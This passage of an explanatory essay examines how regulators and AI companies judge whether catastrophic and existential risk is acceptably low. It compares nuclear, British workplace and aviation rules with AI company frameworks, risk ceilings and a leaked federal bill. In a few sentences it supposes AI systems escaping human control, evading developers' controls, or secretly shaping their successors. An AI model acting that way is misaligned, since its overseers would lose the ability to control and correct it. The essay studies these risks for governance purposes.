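| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3.0*v* | 0.1*v* |

Reducing risk now has a large value only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with a person who faces the same odds every day for a year. The first person should spend heavily on surviving the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time left.

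Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting humanity to become safe soon. One is that humanity will grow wiser, but proponents rarely explain how wisdom would cut risk by several orders of magnitude. Another comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which richer societies gain less from extra consumption and so spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most pessimists blame new technology, and that it assumes societies will spend the right amount on safety. A third reason is that space settlement would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts all natural risks at 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk as a whole. A hostile AI or an engineered disease could probably reach a nearby colony.

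*High risk, low reward* leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI itself ends the danger, a large omission because many of Thorstad's opponents rely on that possibility. The forum critique *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that the risk of nuclear war recurs for as long as the weapons exist, whereas the arrival of superintelligence may be a single transition. If humanity survives it, the risk from AI may not return, and a benign superintelligence might suppress the other risks as well. The critique gives a subjective estimate of 5% or 10% for the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival.

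### How likely does lasting safety have to be?

Uncertainty about later risk raises the value of surviving this century. The Stern Review, a British government study of climate change, used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year. At that rate, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the rate is at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely to be right, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18%, almost all of it from the lower rate. Using the average rate of 0.055% would give only 0.4%, and averaging discount rates causes the same error.

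The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation, so it isn't enough for Thorstad to show that the evidence for a time of perils is inconclusive. In the simple model, surviving this century is worth 5*v* if later risk stays at 20% and a million *v* if it falls to one in a million. A 1% chance that risk falls that far raises the expected value to about 10,000*v*. The expected value stays close to 5*v* only if that chance is well below 5 in a million.

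Thorstad replied in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) that the probability could easily be that low. The high values require risk to be very high now, to fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and to stay low for perhaps a million years or more. He argued that anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes, such as one in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, to which he would give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Chappell answered in the comments that such scenarios are far less credible than a time of perils.

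Chappell is right about expected value, and a probability as low as 5 in a million seems overconfident when a safe transition to advanced AI is one way the risk could fall. But Thorstad is right that the probability needs an argument, because the expected value of survival is almost proportional to it. Lowering the probability from 1% to 0.01% cuts that value about a hundredfold.

Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, thinks such factors hardly matter, because the future could hold 10⁵² people. If that figure has a 0.01% chance of being right, cutting extinction risk by 10⁻²⁰ adds 10²⁸ expected lives. As with Posner's huge values for human extinction, almost any measure would pass a cost-benefit test. A commenter on the post noted that the argument depends on technology that can remove nearly all other risks, an assumption that many people,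 including funders, may reject.

### Why official figures hardly depend on the standing risk

Government analyses mostly avoid this dispute because they discount future benefits and concentrate on people alive today. With a yearly discount rate, the value of surviving now, measured in years of present welfare, is approximately:

1 ÷ (discount rate + yearly extinction risk)

A risk of 1% per century is about 0.01% a year, and a risk of 20% per century is about 0.22% a year.

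| Discount rate | Value of survival at 1% per century | At 20% per century | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 9,950 years | 450 years | 95% |
| 2% | 49.8 years | 45.0 years | 10% |
| 3% | 33.2 years | 31.0 years | 7% |
| 7% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 3% |

Without discounting, the higher risk reduces the value of an absolute cut by 95%. At the 3% and 7% discount rates that American agencies normally use, it reduces that value by at most 7%, because discounting already gives the distant future almost no value.

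In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) treat extinction risk as part of the discount rate. A family of constant size needn't discount the future for ordinary mortality, because births make up for deaths, but nothing makes up for extinction. They conclude that the greater the threat of extinction, the weaker the incentive to invest in preventing it. This effect is small if people already discount heavily for other reasons. Macroeconomic models typically use a discount rate of about 5% a year. When extinction risk is added to that rate, raising the risk from 1% to 20% per century lowers the value of survival by only about 4%.

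Counting only living people gives a similar result. Shulman and Thornley, who leave future generations out of their main case, value a cut of 0.1 percentage points at 181,500 American lives, and their calculation doesn't use the baseline risk. In a full treatment, the baseline would have two small effects. A standing risk of 20% per century would take, on average, about 4% of the remaining years of a person with 40 years left to live. The "dead-anyway" effect works in the opposite direction, slightly raising what people would pay.

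Thorstad accepts that the models do little to weaken the case for safeguards whose benefits to people alive today justify their cost. To a government that judges safeguards by those benefits, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is still worth almost 20 times as much as cutting a 1% risk by a tenth. A donor who counts all future centuries equally and expects the danger to last should value the two cuts the same. Evidence that the risk is high could therefore give the government, but not the donor, a reason to spend more.

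## How do safety rules and AI companies decide that a risk is low enough?

Many safety rules set a limit on risk, either instead of weighing costs against benefits or alongside it. A limit applies to the absolute risk that remains once all safeguards are in place, so the relative reduction a company has to achieve depends on its baseline:

required relative reduction = 1 − limit ÷ baseline risk

Under a risk limit of 0.1%, a company with a baseline risk of 1% must cut that risk by 90%, and a company with a baseline of 0.2% must cut it by half. A company with a baseline of 0.05% doesn't have to do anything, even if it could reduce its risk at almost no cost.

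### Nuclear power in the United States

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals in 1986, seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island. The goals set limits on a plant's risk relative to the risks its neighbours already face. For people within about a mile, the yearly chance of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their chance of dying in all other accidents combined. For people within about ten miles, the chance of a fatal cancer caused by the plant should not exceed 0.1% of their chance of dying of cancer from other causes.

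Accidents then killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, and cancer killed about 2 in 1,000, which gives these limits:

prompt death: 0.1% × 5/10,000 = 5 in 10 million a year

cancer: 0.1% × 2/1,000 = 2 in a million a year

The 0.1% is a fraction of people's other risks, not of the plant's own risk, so the goals cap absolute risk and don't specify a relative reduction.

AI would miss such a goal even on a fairly reassuring forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow, or about 0.018% a year. Since the catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity, the average person's yearly risk of dying in it would be at least 18 in a million, about 35 times the limit for prompt deaths near a nuclear plant. The comparison is rough because the nuclear goal applies to one plant and the forecast covers all AI.

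The safety goals are targets, not licence conditions. By law, every plant must provide "adequate protection" whatever it costs. Under the backfit rule, the commission can require existing plants to make upgrades beyond this level only if they would increase safety substantially and by enough to justify the cost.

The commission has valued each person-rem of radiation avoided (one person receiving a dose of one rem) at about $5,200. It got this figure by multiplying a value of a statistical life of $9 million by the chance that a rem causes a fatal cancer, about 0.058%. Suppose an accident would expose the public to a million person-rem, and a $5 million upgrade would halve the chance of that accident over the plant's remaining 20 years.

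| Yearly chance of the accident | Expected dose avoided | Worth of the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 1 in 100,000 | 200 person-rem | about $1 million |
| From 2 to 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 person-rem | about $10 million |

Leaving aside property damage and clean-up, the upgrade passes the cost test only at the more dangerous plant. Both the safety goals and the cost test therefore use absolute measures. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the commission to revise its regulations within 18 months, so some of these details may change.

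### Britain's "reasonably practicable" rule

Since 1974, British law has required employers to keep risks to workers and the public as low as reasonably practicable. An employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, a test that comes from a 1949 court case about a miner killed by a fall of rock. Under the American Hand formula, by contrast, a company may leave out any precaution that costs more than the expected harm it would prevent. In Britain, the employer also has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

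The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, sorts risks into three bands.

| Yearly risk of death for one person | Band | What the employer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 for the public, or 1 in 1,000 for workers | Unacceptable | Lower the risk or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Between those levels and 1 in a million | Tolerable | Keep reducing it until the next step would cost grossly more than it is worth |
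| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | Maintain existing precautions |

No statute defines how large a gross disproportion is. Regulators have used factors ranging from about 2 for low risks to 10 for high ones. The next table applies these factors to a measure that halves the risk to 1,000 neighbours of a plant for 20 years, with each prevented death valued at £2 million.

| Starting risk per year | Expected deaths prevented | Value of the deaths prevented | Most the plant may have to spend |
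|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in a million | 0.02 | £40,000 | £80,000 (factor of 2) |
| 80 in a million | 0.8 | £1.6 million | £16 million (factor of 10) |

The relative reduction is the same in both rows. The absolute reduction is 40 times larger in the second row, but the required spending is 200 times larger. The British rule therefore uses the absolute level of risk to choose the band and the absolute reduction to value a precaution. It gives each unit of reduction more weight where the baseline risk is high.

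The regulator also considers it intolerable for a single industrial site to have more than a 1-in-5,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people.

### What AI companies promise

The published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe dangerous capabilities, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and the protections a model needs once it has them. They don't give a maximum probability of catastrophe. Each company judges whether the risk that remains after these protections is acceptable.

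#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, explains that the company has given up its earlier, absolute commitment to reduce its own models' risk to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. The company argues that if it paused alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

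In the policy, Anthropic therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. On biological weapons, for example, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its models won't make individuals and small teams "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. The policy doesn't specify how large an increase is significant. A company that judges the increase in relative terms might tolerate a rise in probability from 0.001% to 0.0011% but not to 0.002%, while one that judges it in absolute terms might consider both rises negligible.

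Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on the absolute risk that remains and whether the benefits of its models justify that risk. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve the report. The company may also use marginal risk analysis, arguing that its systems' risks are relatively low given the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve the report.

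Some of Anthropic's promises depend on its rivals. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay for as long as it needs to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If its rivals can all make such a case, it will also delay if necessary to match them. Anthropic does not firmly promise to delay when a close rival has weak safeguards, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. A close rival with weak safeguards is the most important case in a race, because that is when a company gives up the most by being cautious.

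In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI considers it better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments Anthropic wouldn't follow in practice. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company promises not to deploy very capable models until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm. The online forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that it is very unclear what level of assurance would meet this standard.

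The framework lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* linked this provision to growing competition. OpenAI must first announce the change, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but a release by the least careful developer can still lead OpenAI to lower its standard.

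OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The article reports that the company's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing power. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach "Critical", the framework's highest level, for its ability to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards for the release in response.

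#### Google DeepMind and the European code

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework requires a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence) showing that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body decides whether the case is good enough. The framework recommends its protections to the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted similar ones.

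The European Union's Code of Practice, which all three companies have signed, gives developers of the most advanced models a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Each signatory must define levels of risk in measurable terms, decide for itself which levels are acceptable, and add a safety margin. It may go ahead with a model only if it finds the model's risks acceptable.

The code also allows a lighter assessment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses this phrase as a heading, next to "risk acceptance determination", in its template for company frameworks. The comparison is stricter than marginal risk analysis because the earlier model must normally have passed a full assessment itself, and the developer must know a good deal about how it works. The earlier model is therefore usually the developer's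 own, not a careless rival's.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies and concluded that discretionary language limits what regulators can verify. An outsider can check whether a company followed its procedure, but can hardly check whether it met a standard such as "acceptable". Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

### How small marginal risks add up

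Marginal risk is the risk that one product or decision adds to what would exist without it. Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophic attack is 0.1%, and a company may release a model if it raises the current risk by no more than a tenth. Three companies each release eight models, and every model raises the current risk by the full tenth.

| Models released | Yearly risk | Increase from the latest model | Increase since the start |
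|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 10% | 10% |
| 8 | 0.21% | 10% | 114% |
| 16 | 0.46% | 10% | 359% |
| 24 | 0.98% | 10% | 885% |

The risk grows almost tenfold even though every release meets the rule. The last model adds about 0.09 percentage points, nearly as much as the original risk. Each company can truthfully say that its latest model increased the risk only slightly relative to the baseline, because earlier models had already raised that baseline.

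A fixed starting point prevents this. When Anthropic decides whether a model could help create new biological weapons, it partly relies on a comparison with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. OpenAI's framework uses the tools available in 2021 as its starting point. Both companies can still consider what rivals are doing today when they decide whether to release a dangerous model.

Marginal risk can be zero for every company while the total risk is large. If two companies offer equally dangerous models and an attacker needs only one, withdrawing just one wouldn't reduce the risk. If the risk is 1% with the models and zero without them, withdrawing both would reduce it by one percentage point. The two marginal risks add up to zero because each company assumes the other's model will stay available.

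That reasoning is less convincing for AI systems that might escape human control. If three companies each have a system with an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is about 3%. If one company stops, that chance falls by about one percentage point, even though the other two continue. The company can still argue that stopping would lead its rivals to speed up or reduce its influence over them, but it can't claim that its own system adds no risk.

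#### A model of three competing companies

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) extends his model of safety compute to several companies in a race. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all of them, but each company weighs only its own loss. Moving faster also improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. As before, the scenario's 75% risk at full speed is only an example.

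In this scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. If they agreed on a common speed to maximise their joint value, they would take 69 months, and the risk would fall from 75% to about 6%. Racing companies ignore much of this benefit. The calculation also leaves out everything that people outside the companies stand to gain or lose, so the common speed may not be best for society.

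If just one company slows to the common speed, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the risk reduction. This partly supports Anthropic's reason for dropping its unilateral commitment. But it is a reason to adopt a rule that binds every company rather than to accept the remaining risk.

Better safeguards without a speed limit also achieve less in the model. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers the risk from the race from 75% to about 54%. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and doesn't address speed. In the model, the accord doesn't slow the race because each company still gains as much from going faster.

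### A monthly ceiling on risk

The AI Futures Project has proposed a numerical limit on existential risk for every leading American AI company. The government would appoint several independent assessors and give them the same access as a company's employees. Each would estimate the existential risk from the company's planned operations over a set period, and a weighted average of the estimates would have to stay below a ceiling, such as 1% a month.

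In the group's scenario, the policy lowers the total risk from 75% to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three companies, the group calculates, this allows an average risk of roughly 1% a month. The figures fit together if each company runs a 1% risk for about 17 months:

1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 40%

The total depends on how long development lasts. If the policy also stretched development to 30 months and each company stayed at 1%, the total risk would be about 60%. A limit on risk per month therefore doesn't limit the risk of the whole project. Even a much lower ceiling of 0.1% a month adds up over five years:

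1 − 0.999^60 ≈ 5.8%

| Monthly ceiling | One company for a year | One company for five years | Three companies for five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.12% | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 5.8% | 16.5% |
| 1% | 11.4% | 45.3% | 83.6% |

The table assumes that every company's risk is always at the ceiling and that the risks are independent. To keep the total risk for three companies below 1% over five years, the monthly ceiling would have to be about 0.006%. A regulator who cares about the total could instead set a cumulative budget, so that a company that used most of its allowance early would have to be much safer later.

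The AI Futures Project concedes that a 1% monthly risk is enormously high by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% monthly risk, spread over roughly 730 hours, is about 14,000 times that limit, and the harm would be far worse than a plane crash.

#### When the ceiling would matter

A ceiling has the most effect when development is most dangerous. Gan's version of the scenario puts three quarters of the danger into the last three months of an 18-month race. If the total risk at full speed is 75% and the three companies share it equally, each runs a risk of about 0.8% a month for the first 15 months and about 11% a month after that. A ceiling of 1% a month would require no reduction at first and then a relative reduction of about 91%. If the total risk is 25% instead, each company's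 risk in the last three months is about 2.4% a month, and the same ceiling requires a relative reduction of 58%.

People who disagree about the baseline risk could therefore support the same ceiling, even though they would expect it to require different amounts of caution. But they would also have to accept the assessors' risk estimates, and they would disagree about those too.

The AI Futures Project sees other advantages over a simple slowdown. A company that discovered its AI was secretly trying to shape the AI's successor would have reason to withdraw that AI and to choose a safer design that needs more computing power, not just to work more slowly. However, under a monthly assessment, companies get little credit for research that produces results only years later.

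The ceiling would also depend partly on what rivals do. The group suggests setting it at the level the United States could achieve alone, tightening it if China adopts similar rules and relaxing it if China speeds up. The ceiling would then be based more on what is possible in a race than on what people would willingly accept.

### Rules triggered by the size of a harm

Some proposed laws define unacceptable danger by the number of casualties or the cost of the damage. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

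Under the bill's main test, as summarised in Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

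The two thresholds are roughly consistent, since $1 billion corresponds to about 70 deaths at the transport department's figure of $14.2 million per death prevented. But serious injuries count as much as deaths, so a danger of 51 serious injuries, such as broken backs, would qualify even though a danger of 49 deaths would not.

The trigger does not specify a probability. A 90% chance of killing 60 people means 54 expected deaths, while a 0.01% chance of killing 800 million means 80,000. A court might well find the first risk foreseeable and imminent but not the second, even though the second carries almost 1,500 times as many expected deaths. The British criterion for large accidents also starts at 50 deaths, but it specifies a yearly probability of 1 in 5,000, so an operator can tell whether a plant meets it.

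The word "imminent" is a problem for dangers that build up slowly. An AI system that gradually gained influence over its successors might not pose an imminent risk until it was too late to stop. The list of causes also leaves out chemical weapons and disasters that nobody has anticipated.

The trigger also doesn't measure how much good blocking the model would do. An order blocking a new model might barely lower the risk of an attack if an equally dangerous one were already available from another company, but it might remove nearly all of that risk if the new model were the only one of its kind.

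#### Who would decide

Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the court would give no deference to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the bill doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

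Suppose that blocking a model would cost users and the company $5 billion, and that the model has a 0.1% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from leaving it available is $10 billion, so blocking it has a net benefit of $5 billion. A court that weighed only the harm from the order would count just the $5 billion loss. The department has to prove the danger before the court can act, but the court would not compare the size of that danger with the cost of removing it.

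The draft would also prevent states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and it would not let the department define what counts as safe. After safety advocates criticized the draft, Anthropic said it would revise part of it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Hashim reported that the company's head of federal affairs called the language overriding state laws "not precise enough".

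### Are limits better than cost-benefit tests?

A limit has several advantages over a cost-benefit test. It doesn't require anyone to put a price on human extinction, and it can protect people who would bear a risk without sharing in the benefits. It also stops a company from using large expected profits to justify an extreme danger.

The main weakness of a risk limit is that it gives companies just below it no incentive to reduce their risk further. A company with a monthly risk of 0.9% would comply with a 1% limit without buying a $1 billion safeguard that could halve its risk. If the potential loss were $10 trillion, that safeguard would reduce the expected loss by $45 billion in a single month. A limit also ignores benefits, so it treats an AI system that might cure cancer the same way as an equally dangerous one that writes advertisements.

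Combining the two, as Britain does, avoids much of this. The ceiling rules out the worst risks, and below it companies must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost far more than it is worth. Using this approach for AI, however, requires an estimate of the absolute risk to apply the ceiling and an estimate of the absolute risk reduction to judge each safeguard.

#### Who estimates the risk

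Nuclear engineers can at least test valves and pumps, count past failures and calculate how several failures together could cause an accident. Even so, accidents can happen more often than the target. American regulators use a benchmark of one severely damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of reactor operation, but commercial power reactors worldwide have had about five in roughly 20,000 years, or one in 4,000. Three of the five had a shared cause, the tsunami that hit Fukushima.

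AI assessors have no comparable record, so the choice of assessors could determine whether a company passes. Suppose four assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 5%. The average is 1.45%, which exceeds a 1% limit. Without the highest estimate, the average is 0.27% and the company passes. The AI Futures Project would keep each assessor's weight the same for every company, which prevents a regulator from adjusting the weights case by case but doesn't determine who should be appointed.

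Companies would also have a strong incentive to press for low estimates, since their own possible loss is much smaller than society's. In the leaked bill, evaluators could certify themselves. Hashim quotes a legal researcher who expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A proposal by ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, would give the government more control. The government would set binding standards, accredit the evaluators and eventually assign one to each developer for each type of risk, so a company couldn't shop around for a lenient one.

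In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would examine the company's models and safeguards from the inside, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Better access should improve risk estimates, but the arrangement is voluntary and does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

The alternative to a risk ceiling is to regulate something easier to measure. The AI Futures Project suggests, for example, that companies devote at least 70% of computing power to outside customers and 25% to safety research that they publish. Auditors could check these shares without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. The group prefers a well-run risk ceiling in principle but admits fixed shares are harder to manipulate and harder for a government to use against a company it dislikes.

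#### When nobody can meet the limit

A risk limit has little effect unless someone is willing to stop the activity when the limit can't be met. In Britain, an employer whose risk is in the unacceptable band normally has to end the activity. The AI Futures Project thinks that keeping the risk to even 1% a month might be extremely difficult while AI is improving very quickly. An enforced limit could then amount to a ban on further development until safety research catches up, and its supporters should be prepared for that.

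When an assessment is late or inconclusive, whether a model can be released depends on the rule's default. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, under which the evaluator couldn't block a model and a developer could release it if the evaluator missed a deadline. A developer could therefore release a model whose risk was still uncertain. A rule that requires approval first would tend to delay such a model, so a slow regulator could hold back a safe and useful system.

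A voluntary limit is even weaker, because the company can rewrite it. Anthropic abandoned its commitment to absolute risk levels before the situation it feared had arisen. More recently, OpenAI has called for limits that would apply to several companies, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each agreed threshold, but the proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold should be or what a company would have to do to pass it. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, and that this weakened its competitive position somewhat.
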